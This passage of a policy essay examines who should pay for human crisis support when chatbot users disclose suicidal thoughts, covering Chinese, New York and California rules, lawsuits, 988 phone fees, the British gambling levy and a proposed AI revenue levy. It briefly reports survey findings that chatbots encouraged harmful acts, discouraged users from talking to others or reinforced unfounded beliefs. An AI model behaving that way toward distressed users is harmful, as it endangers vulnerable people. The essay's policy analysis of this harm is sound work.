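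An alert to an emergency contact does what the largest group was trying to avoid. Varadarajan and colleagues didn't ask about such alerts, so we can't tell how many respondents would have accepted one. But some Chinese users may respond to the rule by hiding what they feel or giving a false contact. A counsellor in the conversation could at least ask the user first who is safe to call.

The study offers some support for a gentler approach. Respondents whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were very popular but had no detectable link to contacting a professional. These are correlations based on people's memories, and a chatbot may suggest friends more often to people who have them.

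### The case for and against sending in a human

The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a takeover could make a crisis worse, Singer and Sheehan report. A user who thought she was talking privately to a machine would suddenly find a stranger in the conversation. She might feel watched, close the app and never mention suicide to a chatbot again.

Unlike the cheaper options, though, takeover spares the user from having to ring anyone, wait in another queue or explain herself again. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% of respondents said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Someone who won't call or has nobody to name as a contact may get little help from a phone number or an alert.

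A counsellor can also ask questions and find out within minutes whether a sentence is a joke, a memory or a plan, which social media moderators and school monitoring companies often have to guess. That could spare some users a police visit and some families a frightening message. A counsellor can also stop a chatbot that is making things worse. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, two-thirds of people with active suicidal thoughts said an AI had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief.

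The main argument for requiring companies to employ the counsellors is that they would then pay for their own false alarms and couldn't pass every difficult conversation to a public crisis line. At RMB 3 to 6 per user per year, a large companion service could probably afford it. Industry estimates put the Chinese market for AI companions at RMB 50 billion in 2025, according to Just Security.

The strongest practical argument against a mandate is that companies would have more trouble finding counsellors than paying them. If several large companies each needed hundreds at once, they would probably recruit from hospitals and crisis lines, which would then have to raise pay or leave posts empty. A company might also fill its rota with untrained staff who read from a script. An inspector can easily count the people on duty, as Germany's experience with moderation staff suggests, but can't easily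 judge whether they are good at talking to someone who wants to die. Ten salaries might force a small app to close.

Asking the user first would answer much of Daum's objection. The chatbot could acknowledge what the user has said, show a crisis line, and offer to bring in a trained person, who would see the conversation only if the user agreed. This warm handoff comes close to the reply that survey respondents liked best. If 22% of flagged users accepted, roughly the share of respondents who ranked immediate human contact first, the large service with better software would need 14 counsellors on duty instead of 52. Keeping 14 on duty would take 70 employees and cost about RMB 8.4 million a year.

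Some of the people who refused to talk to a counsellor would be in the greatest danger, and an offer alone would not protect them. The chatbot could keep talking to them and offer again later, since someone who refuses to talk to a stranger at midnight may feel differently an hour later. A counsellor would still have to be on duty to take the conversation then.

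## California and New York: a duty to refer without a duty to fund

California and New York require companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but not to help pay for it. Neither state requires the on-call counsellor that China's regulator proposed and then dropped. Some families are trying to make companies pay in another way, by suing them after a death.

### What the two laws require

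New York acted first, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which made it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When a user expresses either, the company must show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

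Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026, a company may operate a companion chatbot in California only if it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a similar referral notice, and the company must publish the protocol's details online. From July 2027, the company must also report its referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

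California's law probably covers more products than New York's. New York's law applies only to a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research or efficiency, and that exemption could cover a general assistant. California's law covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, and exempts only those used solely for research or productivity. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that California's definition is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots.

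In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It requires a company to do more than show a notice if the company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets the company comply by alerting the parents or by giving the child a direct way to contact 988, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that the company would have to alert the parents. The one-touch panel that Google introduced in Gemini in April 2026 already comes close to providing direct contact with 988.

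| | New York | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Mostly from July 2027 |
| Duty to a suicidal user | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Refer the child; in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or offer direct access to 988 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
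| Amount | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 per affected child in penalties; actual losses for a harmed child |
| Who receives the money | State suicide prevention fund | The injured person | Prosecutors' offices; the harmed child |

New York's fund is the only way these laws direct AI companies' money to suicide prevention. A company that broke the law every day for a year could owe the fund up to about $5.5 million. But obeying the law costs very little, and if every company does so by displaying the hotline number, the fund gets nothing from them, however many people call.

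OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), said companies generally prefer that all their competitors face the same requirements. OpenAI already pays for parental alerts, so a law that makes rivals build something similar costs OpenAI less than it costs them.

### What other states added in 2026

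Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. None of the provisions they describe sets a staffing level or requires payments to crisis lines. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, a company must use clinical expertise to decide how its AI will respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources.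 The company may have to pay clinicians to design that response, but it doesn't have to employ one to talk to the user. Washington lets companies choose between automated and human responses, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The closest thing to a staffing rule applies to AI therapy. Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont let a company offer AI therapy only if a licensed clinician conducts the treatment, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a list published by an app company. A company that sells therapy must therefore pay for a clinician. The company behind a general chatbot can avoid that expense by not calling it a therapist, even if many people use it as one.

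Much of the cost therefore depends on how a law defines the chatbots it covers, and companies lobby over those definitions. TechNet, a trade group, objected that SB 243 would cover general-purpose models. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

### The phone calls missing from the budget

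Before California's legislators voted on SB 243, they received an estimate of its cost to the state. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (September 2025), called the cost of collecting the reports "minor and absorbable" but warned of a potentially significant cost to the courts, at about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time. It did not mention the cost of answering calls from the people whom companies would have to refer. In Oregon, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026) told legislators to expect a "minimal fiscal impact" from their law.

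The Californian analysis left out the cost to crisis lines, which can be roughly estimated for ChatGPT alone. If 12% of the 180,000 Americans a week assumed earlier to be at risk live in California, and each sees one referral a week, ChatGPT would make about 1.1 million referrals there a year. At an assumed uptake of 5%, crisis lines would receive 56,000 contacts a year, nearly a quarter of what the state's largest centre handled in 2025. Answering them would cost $1.1 million at $20 per contact, or $9 million at Kansas's $160.

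ChatGPT was already referring users before the law took effect, so the law did not cause most of that cost. If 8% of these users had previously seen no crisis line's number, showing them one would add about 90,000 referrals and 4,500 contacts a year, at a cost of $90,000 to $720,000. The effect could be larger for companion apps that had never shown a number. The analysts may have been right that SB 243 would add little to the budget, but they did not indicate that they had checked.

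Crisis services may welcome the extra calls anyway. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* praises Oregon's new law because a teenager could previously describe a crisis in detail and get a reply that did not mention help. Crisis services exist to help such teenagers, but they still have to find counsellors to take the calls.

### What California's reports will show

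California's first reports, due from July 2027, will cover referrals made in 2026. Each company must report how many referral notices it issued and describe its protocols, and the Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. Washington will require companies to publish their yearly referral counts themselves, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Oregon's legislature amended its bill so that companies post their yearly reports on a public website instead of sending them to the state health authority.

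These counts will be useful because companies have published so little. A crisis line could see whether referrals are growing and which companies make the most referrals. If 988 also asked people where they found the number, it could estimate how often a referral leads to a contact. For example, if companies reported a million notices in California and 30,000 people there told 988 that a chatbot had sent them, about 3% of notices would have led to a contact.

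Companies' yearly totals will be harder to compare because SB 243 doesn't explain how to count repeated notices or whether to include users outside California. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one shows a banner once per conversation while the other shows it after each of ten messages. The first company would report 1,000 notices and the second 10,000. The second may look more dangerous or more helpful, depending on the reader, though it has the same number of users in trouble. A yearly total also can't show whether referrals arrive mainly at night, which a manager planning shifts most needs to know.

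The reports will not show how many users pressed the button, reached a counsellor or were safe a week later. Companies that want to disclose this information would have to publish it elsewhere, because the law allows the reports to include "only the information listed". That restriction protects users' privacy, but the total number of button presses would not identify anyone.

The July 2025 draft of the law would have required more informative reports. *SB 243* (2025), another analysis by the California Legislature, says companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. Amendments in September replaced both counts with the number of referrals and removed the audits. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. The final law still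 requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to report the results.

With the detection count, researchers could have estimated how often a company recognised a crisis without making a referral. The number of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been even more valuable, because it concerns harm the company might have caused. Under the final law, if a company's referrals fell, nobody could tell whether it had fixed a dangerous chatbot or stopped looking for people in distress.

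### How the threat of damages could pay for prevention

Legislators can also make a company responsible for harm and let it decide how to prevent it. The usual economic argument is that a company which expects to pay for a death will spend money to avoid it, as long as this is cheaper than paying. In a simple case, it will hire a safety team if:

cost of the team < deaths prevented × chance of paying for each × damages per death

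Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year and the company would owe $5 million for each. A team of reviewers and counsellors costing $20 million would prevent six of them. If the company always had to pay, it would hire the team, because that would save it $30 million. A second $20 million team might prevent only one more death, which would save $5 million, so the company wouldn't hire it.

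Whether the company hires the first team depends heavily on how likely it is to pay damages. If families sued and won in a quarter of cases, the team would save the company only $7.5 million, and the company wouldn't hire it. The company would hire the team only if it expected to pay in more than two-thirds of cases. Courts can correct for this by awarding larger damages when they find a company responsible. If one death in four led to payment, damages of $20 million in each successful case would restore the original incentive.

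State laws add smaller damages that are easier to claim. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can recover at least $1,000 without proving a larger loss. Oregon also lets users sue for fixed damages, and Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546 the first chatbot law with real teeth* describes companies' choice as "prevent or pay". The law firm suggests that companies check whether their insurance covers such claims. Insurance would weaken the incentive to prevent harm if every company paid the same premium, but it could strengthen that incentive if insurers charged more for dangerous chatbots.

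### What families allege and companies answer

The best-known case led to Adam's Law. Adam Raine was 16 when he died, and his parents say that ChatGPT guided him to the decision to end his life, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026). They sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Other families have also brought wrongful-death suits against the company.

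Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that Character.AI's design had drawn him into compulsive use and sexually inappropriate conversations. The company argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. According to AlgeriaTech, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to a mediated settlement in January 2026. The settlement leaves open whether a chatbot company is legally responsible for such a death.

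Google gave a similar answer to the Florida family's suit over Gemini, pointing to the chatbot's repeated referrals.

California's SB 243 does not make referral a complete defence. A company keeps its duties under other laws, so a family can still argue that a chatbot was dangerous in the rest of the conversation, even if it displayed a crisis line's number 100 times. If courts did accept referral as a complete defence, displaying the number would protect the company from most of the cost of a death.

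### Where lawsuits fall short

Families will often find it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. If ChatGPT has 120 million weekly users in the United States and their suicide rate is roughly the national one, 14 per 100,000 a year, nearly 17,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT has no effect. Many may have discussed their despair with it. A family has to show that the conversation made a difference, and the company can point to an earlier illness, a bereavement or a previous attempt.

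Chat records make this easier than it would be after a private conversation between two people. Adam's Law will help by requiring companies to keep records of certain conversations for at least three years after a child's death or serious self-harm. But a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, not what the user would have done without it.

Private settlements also make it hard for other companies to learn what a mistake costs. Facebook's $52 million settlement with its moderators was public, so a rival could work out what it might owe its own staff. TechNet argued that private suits encourage settlements that are not public, and wanted the attorney general to enforce SB 243 instead. Enforcement by the attorney general would give companies clearer guidance, but it would leave an injured family waiting for an official to act. Neither approach would do much about a small app company with $500,000,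 which can't lose more than that however much harm it does.

Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to refer people who don't need help. Suppose an unneeded banner costs a company one cent by annoying users, while omitting a needed one could cost it $1,000. Showing the banner then saves money whenever the chance of having to pay the $1,000 is greater than one in 100,000. A cautious company would put crisis numbers in conversations about sad novels. Most of those users wouldn't call, so the direct cost to crisis lines might be small, but users who see the banner every day may stop noticing it.

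A worse response would be to avoid the subject. A company that looked only at its legal costs might end the conversation as soon as a user mentioned suicide, because families can sue over a death but nobody pays the company when its chatbot talks someone out of suicide. The company might also make its software less sensitive to signs of danger, because the duty in Adam's Law to alert a parent or offer direct access to 988 begins only when the company "determines" that the danger is credible and imminent.

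The best argument for liability is that the government doesn't have to decide how many counsellors each company needs. In the Chinese examples, that number ranged from 10 for a small app to about 8,200 for Doubao, and it changed with the accuracy of the software. A single ratio would be wrong for most companies. A company that has to pay for its failures can compare hiring counsellors with improving its detector or retraining its model, and it knows far more about its users than an inspector does. Liability can also cover a chatbot that encourages a user over months of conversation, which a staffing rule might miss.

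I think this makes liability a sensible way to stop chatbots from doing harm but a poor way to fund human help. Any damages go to a family after someone has died. If the threat of damages persuades a company to hire its own counsellors, crisis lines may get some relief. But a crisis line that receives 50,000 extra calls because every chatbot correctly displays its number has no claim under SB 243, since no company has broken the law.

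## Levies: what phone fees and the British gambling levy suggest for AI

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry whose revenue the government sets aside for a stated purpose. It could fund a crisis line without anyone having to prove that a company broke the law. Twelve US states already add a charge to phone bills to help fund the 988 crisis line, and Britain makes gambling companies pay for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm.

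### The 988 charge on phone bills

The law that created the 988 number in 2020 also lets states charge phone customers for it, much as they do for the 911 emergency number. States may spend the money only on routing calls to crisis centres, and on staff and services that respond directly to people who contact 988.

Most of the charges are small. Eight of the twelve states charge a flat fee of between 7 and 40 cents per line each month, according to Vibrant's *Report on State Appropriations for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026). Delaware charges 60 cents, and Illinois and New Mexico add a percentage to the bill. Vermont charges 72 cents, but 988 gets money only after four other programmes have received their full budgets.

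Nine states collected more than $174 million in 988 fees in 2024, according to the Federal Communications Commission's report to Congress, the *Fourth Annual 988 Fee Accountability Report* (2025). The table shows four that charged the fee for the whole year. The last column is revenue divided by approximate population.

| State | Monthly charge per line | Collected in 2024 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
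| Washington | 40 cents | $46.7 million | $5.90 |
| California | 8 cents | $44.3 million | $1.10 |
| Nevada | 35 cents | $14.9 million | $4.50 |
| Delaware | 60 cents | $9.2 million | $8.80 |

Washington collected slightly more from its phone fee than California did, with a fifth of California's population, and the fee covered about 83% of Washington's spending on 988. If every state raised as much per resident as Washington, the total would be about $2 billion a year, more than ten times what the nine states collected in 2024.

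A dedicated charge can still shrink. Colorado's 988 fee fell from 27 cents a phone line in 2023 to 14 cents in 2024 and 7 cents in 2025, while national demand for 988 was rising.

States can also spend the money on other things, as New York, New Jersey and Rhode Island, among other states, have done with part of their 911 fees. The FCC has not found this with 988 fees, but it noted that the laws in Delaware, Maryland, Oregon and Washington may allow wider spending. Delaware's law, for example, permits any other purpose that the yearly budget law authorises. The FCC did not have enough information to find that these four states had diverted money, and warned that vague answers could lead to such a finding in future.

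### Why most states don't have one

Advocates describe the fee as steady and painless. *988 Fee FAQs* (2025), a guide from the association of state mental health directors (NASMHPD), suggests telling voters that 25 cents a month is only $3 a year and that they have paid a similar fee for 911 since 1997.

There is less evidence on why other legislatures have held back, but Texas offers some clues. In 2025 it created a trust fund for 988 but put no money in it. The fund can accept private donations, but *‘The proof is in the pudding’* (Beaubien, 2025) reported that none had arrived by late December. José Menéndez, a state senator who sponsored the fund, said it was very difficult to get money out of the legislature. Thomas Kim, a psychiatrist with the Texas Medical Association, thought phone charges worked but worried about whether they were fair.

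Kim has a point, because a cleaner and a surgeon pay the same 40 cents. Maryland deals with this by exempting people in a federal programme that discounts phone service for those on low incomes. Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Nebraska and Utah avoid the charge by using recurring appropriations for 988 instead, according to Georgetown CCF's *988 Mental Health Crisis Line Evolves Nationally, States Seek Stable Funding* (2025).

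States could not simply copy the phone charge for AI, because many people use chatbots for free and have no bill to add it to. AI companies would have to pay instead, as gambling companies do in Britain.

### How Britain charges gambling companies

Before April 2025, British gambling companies had to give money each year to organisations working on gambling harm, but could choose how much, and some gave as little as £1. The statutory levy replaced this with fixed rates, most of them a percentage of gross gambling yield, the money a company keeps after paying out winnings. The government's *Statutory gambling levy* (2025) lists the rates.

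| Type of business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls, adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |
| Charity and local authority lotteries | 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes |

The National Lottery is exempt, and a company that would owe less than £10 pays nothing. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The Gambling Commission values the British market at £17.5 billion, so the industry as a whole pays about 0.7% of that.

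Half of the British gambling levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The treatment share, about £60 million, goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, which decide which services to pay for. *The fragility of gambling recovery care* (Storer, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.4 million adults with a gambling problem, so the treatment money comes to about £43 for each of them. Most won't seek treatment in any one year, so the amount per person treated is considerably higher.

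Gambling companies no longer choose which charities get the money, but Google chooses which crisis lines receive its grant. A crisis line that hopes for a share therefore has a reason not to criticise Gemini, and a levy would remove that pressure.

### A difficult first year for the helpline

The British levy raised money much faster than the money reached charities. Murray (2025), a government minister, told Parliament that companies had to pay by 1 October 2025, but voluntary organisations in England could not draw on the prevention money until April 2026. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the industry's donations, closed in March 2026. SBC News' *Government clears the air for gambling charities with transition grants* (2026) reported that the government offered three months of grants to help charities between the old system and the new one. By November, England's prevention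 fund had named 40 charities and groups, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026).

The effects on GamCare, the charity that runs the National Gambling Helpline, are a warning for crisis lines. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) describes its accounts for the year to March 2026, the last before levy-funded contracts began. The charity received £19.9 million, spent £14.8 million and saved the rest because it didn't know how much it would receive later. Its average workforce fell from the equivalent of 241 full-time employees to 198, although the helpline and its online services handled more than 114,000 contacts.

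GamCare now has contracts for the helpline and for treatment in four English regions, but its treatment contracts last only one year. Most of its funders pay in arrears, so it must pay its staff before it is reimbursed. A charity with £16 million in reserves can do that, but a small crisis line might not be able to meet its payroll. The government also plans another reorganisation, abolishing NHS England and making local health boards responsible for the contracts from April 2027.

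It is too early to judge whether the levy has reduced gambling harm. Almost 97% of people who completed GamCare's treatment and answered its survey reported a positive change, but this figure comes from the old system and excludes people who dropped out. Murray (2026), in *Gambling*, said the government expected to publish its first annual report on the spending that summer.

### Chicago taxes social media, but nobody taxes AI for crisis care

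A brief search found no proposal in any country to make AI companies pay for crisis services, though it could have missed a minor bill. The closest was a bill in the US Congress that addresses chatbots' effects on young people. It would authorise the health department to spend $3 million on research and $5 million on outreach to parents and teachers, according to the *Addictive Design Act Section by Section* from Rep. Balint's office. Chatbot companies would have to share data with the researchers, but the money would come from public funds.

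Proposals to charge social media companies are older. Simon Stevens, who ran the NHS in England until 2021, said such companies should help pay to treat the mental health problems they cause (PoliticsHome, *NHS chief calls for levy on social media firms*). Britain introduced a 2% tax on some digital companies' revenue in 2020 but did not set the proceeds aside for mental health.

Since January 2026, Chicago has taxed for-profit social media companies that collect data from more than 100,000 Chicago consumers in a year, according to Reed Smith's *NetChoice is first to challenge Chicago’s social media amusement tax* (2026). The rate is 50 cents a month for each user above the first 100,000. The city first expected the tax to raise $31 million a year for mental health programmes, according to Miller's *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax* (2026). It now expects $48.6 million for 2026.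 At $6 per user per year, that is about 8 million taxed users in a city of 2.7 million people, because somebody who uses four apps is counted four times.

The city spent none of this money in the first year in case it lost in court. WTTW News' *Johnson’s Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M* (2026) describes the mayor's plan to start spending it in 2027. The public health department would get $41 million to hire 178 people. Some would staff a reopened mental health clinic or answer emergency calls from people in distress in place of police officers, while others would track infectious diseases. Much of the rest would go to violence prevention and victims of gender-based violence. City council member Nicole Lee objected that "we may have to return money we have already spent".

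NetChoice, a technology trade group, is suing over the tax, arguing that it violates free speech by singling out certain publishers. The next hearing is on 8 December. Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Rolls Out Social Media Amusement Tax* describes another argument, that several places could tax the same user if they copied Chicago. That may happen from 1 January 2027, when Illinois plans to start charging social media companies with at least a million users in the state $165,000 a month, plus 50 cents for each user above a million. A large app could then owe 50 cents to the city and another 50 cents to the state for the same person in Chicago.

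Illinois expects $200 million a year, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026), which does not mention any plan to reserve the money for mental health. NetChoice has sued there too, citing a federal law that forbids states and cities from imposing "multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". In August 2026, Maryland's tax court ruled against the state's digital advertising tax (Talamonti, *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes*, 2026).

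A state that wants an AI levy should therefore expect a lawsuit and perhaps a year or more in which it can't safely spend the money. Congress could avoid part of the problem, because the federal law on electronic commerce restricts only states and local governments. Challengers could still make the free-speech argument, and Congress would have to agree on a tax.

### Charging by revenue, by user or by referral

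Whatever a government charges for, companies will try to have less of it. The table compares three possible bases for an AI levy.

| Basis | How a company could pay less | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Book income under a product the levy doesn't cover | Ignores how many users are in distress |
| Users | Limit free accounts | Charges as much for a free user as for a paying one |
| Referrals | Refer fewer people | Discourages the help it is meant to fund |

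A charge per referral looks fairest because it follows the cost most closely, but it would give companies a financial reason to refer fewer people. The earlier assumptions were 180,000 Americans at risk a week, one referral each, 5% of referrals leading to a contact, and $20 per contact. On those figures, the average referral costs a crisis line $1, and OpenAI would pay about $9.4 million a year. If it made its software less sensitive and referred 10% fewer people, it would save about $940,000 a year, and crisis lines would receive 46,800 fewer contacts. A company might also pay several times for one person if it repeated the crisis number in a long conversation.

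A charge per user doesn't penalise referral, and the rate could be very low. The 468,000 contacts a year in this example would cost $9 million to $75 million, depending on the centre. If ChatGPT has 120 million weekly users in the United States, that is 8 to 62 cents per user per year. Even the higher amount is about a tenth of Chicago's rate. However, a company that earns nothing from free users might accept fewer of them, and some people turn to a chatbot because they can't afford anything else. The government would also have to decide how to count people who have two accounts or none.

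Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to the tax authorities, but it is a poor measure of users' distress. Suppose a companion app has 5 million weekly users in the United States and $10 million in annual revenue. Under a 0.1% levy, it would pay $10,000 a year. If its users are at risk as often as ChatGPT's and follow the same referral pattern, they would contact crisis lines 19,500 times a year, which would cost $390,000 at $20 per contact. A company that sold $10 million of coding software to banks would also pay $10,000, though it would probably send nobody to a crisis line.

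Britain faced a similar problem and set different rates for different kinds of gambling. An AI levy could charge companion apps 1% of revenue, general assistants 0.1% and business software nothing. The companion app in the example would pay $100,000, which is still too little but much closer to enough. Companies would argue over which products belonged in which group, as they already do over the definitions in state chatbot laws. I would still base the levy on revenue, with several rates, because the alternatives give companies a reason to turn away people who need help.

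### What 0.1% of one company's revenue would buy

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $17 million for the quarter, or $68 million a year if revenue stayed at that level. The annual amount is 29% of the $231 million a year that SAMHSA offered for administering 988, and nearly seven times Google's voluntary grant to crisis lines.

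A levy of 0.34% would match the whole $231 million. Anthropic alone would pay $748 million a year at 1.1%, the British rate for online gambling.

With $68 million, crisis lines could employ about 800 more full-time counsellors at $40 an hour. That would keep about 160 on duty around the clock, since each post needs five employees. The same money would cover all 468,000 extra contacts in the ChatGPT example at $20 each, or about 90% of them at the Kansas figure of $160 each.

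These comparisons overstate what 988 would receive from Anthropic, because Anthropic earns its revenue worldwide and other countries would want a share. If the levy covered only US revenue, and that were half the total, it would raise $34 million. Exempting business software would reduce the levy further, because Anthropic sells a lot of AI to businesses. But the calculation leaves out OpenAI, Google, Meta and every other AI company.

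### Paying for distress that AI mostly didn't cause

AI companies can reasonably ask why they should pay a levy for human help. Most of the users who tell ChatGPT about their despair would probably have felt it anyway, and other businesses, such as bookshops, don't pay a levy for having depressed customers.

Britain charges gambling companies because their product causes some of the harm. American phone customers pay because the phone network is how people reach help, even though the customers did not cause anyone's crisis. The American reasoning could also support an AI levy, since people now disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots and AI companies rely on crisis lines to make their products safer. When ChatGPT shows the 988 number, OpenAI is using a service that it would otherwise have to build or do without.

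This reasoning supports a small charge better than a large one. If chatbots turn out to reduce calls to crisis lines, a high levy would penalise companies for saving those lines money. A government could start at a low rate and require companies to supply the data needed to measure how chatbots affect call numbers. The British levy similarly pays for research alongside treatment.

Once an AI company has paid its 0.1% levy, its managers may also feel that distressed users are the government's responsibility and cut the team that reviews dangerous conversations. A levy on revenue costs the same whether the company refers a thousand users to human help or a million, so it gives the company no reason to do better. The levy therefore shouldn't replace the duties in state laws or a family's right to sue, and the law should state plainly that payment is no defence.

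### When new money replaces old

A levy helps crisis lines only to the extent that governments don't withdraw their own money:

gain for crisis lines = levy revenue − public funding withdrawn

Minnesota shows how a phone charge can replace existing funding without anyone behaving badly. Its legislature gave 988 a one-time grant of $4 million to fund operations until the charge began in September 2024. The charge should bring in $9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and Vibrant lists no general appropriation for 2026–27. If the charge replaced the grant, 988 gained about $5 million a year, not $9 million.

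Some supporters see this as an advantage. NASMHPD advises officials that a charge can reduce pressure on general funds and free them for other programmes. That argument may win votes in a legislature, but crisis lines would gain only $8 million if an AI levy raised $68 million and Congress then cut $60 million from 988. One safeguard would be to give levy money only to states that keep their own spending at or above the previous year's level. Congress would be harder to bind because it can change its own rules in the next budget.

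The government would also have to decide which crisis lines get a share. Only about 200 of 573 American hotline centres belonged to the 988 network in 2024, according to KFF. If all the money went through 988, the others would get nothing, even if chatbots referred people to them.

### Small companies and free models

Most levies exempt small companies, but some of the riskiest chatbots may come from them. Under the Illinois rule, an app with 999,999 users in the state would pay nothing, while one with a million would pay almost $2 million a year. Chicago avoids this jump by charging only for the users above its threshold.

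Gambling companies in Britain need a licence, so the regulator has a list of them and can charge almost all of them. No such list exists for chatbots. But Britain also charges the companies that supply gambling software, and an AI levy could similarly charge the large developers whose models many small apps pay to use. The developers could pay the levy on those sales and include it in the price.

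A levy on revenue wouldn't reach open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without paying the developer. A hobbyist who runs one as a companion for 2,000 people earns little or nothing to tax. The lost revenue would be small, since a few large companies earn most of the money in AI, and a crisis line funded by those companies would still answer the hobbyist's users. A more serious problem is that a high levy could push people from an assistant that refers them to a crisis line to a free one that doesn't. A 0.1% levy would add only two cents to a $20 monthly subscription, which is unlikely to drive anyone away.

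### Turning money into counsellors

Crisis lines could not spend a large new levy well in its first year. They would have to recruit people, train them and find supervisors, and many already struggle to hire. If every centre tried to expand at once, some of the money would go to higher pay for existing counsellors. That might reduce turnover, but the levy would add fewer new staff than the calculation above suggests.

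US states set aside $188 million for problem gambling services in the 2025 fiscal year and spent about $145 million, according to Tupikova (2026), in *US States Spent $145m of the $188m Set Aside for Problem Gambling*. Slow hiring, slow contracts or cautious officials may explain why the remaining $43 million didn't pay for help that year.

A government could avoid some of these delays by announcing the levy a year early, starting at a low rate and using the first payments for training. Contracts of three to five years, paid in advance, would let a centre hire permanent staff instead of building up savings as GamCare did. The old funding should continue until the new contracts have started. The fund would also need a legal right to keep unspent money for later years. Otherwise, if it collected $68 million and crisis lines could use only $20 million at first, legislators might spend the other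 $48 million on something else.
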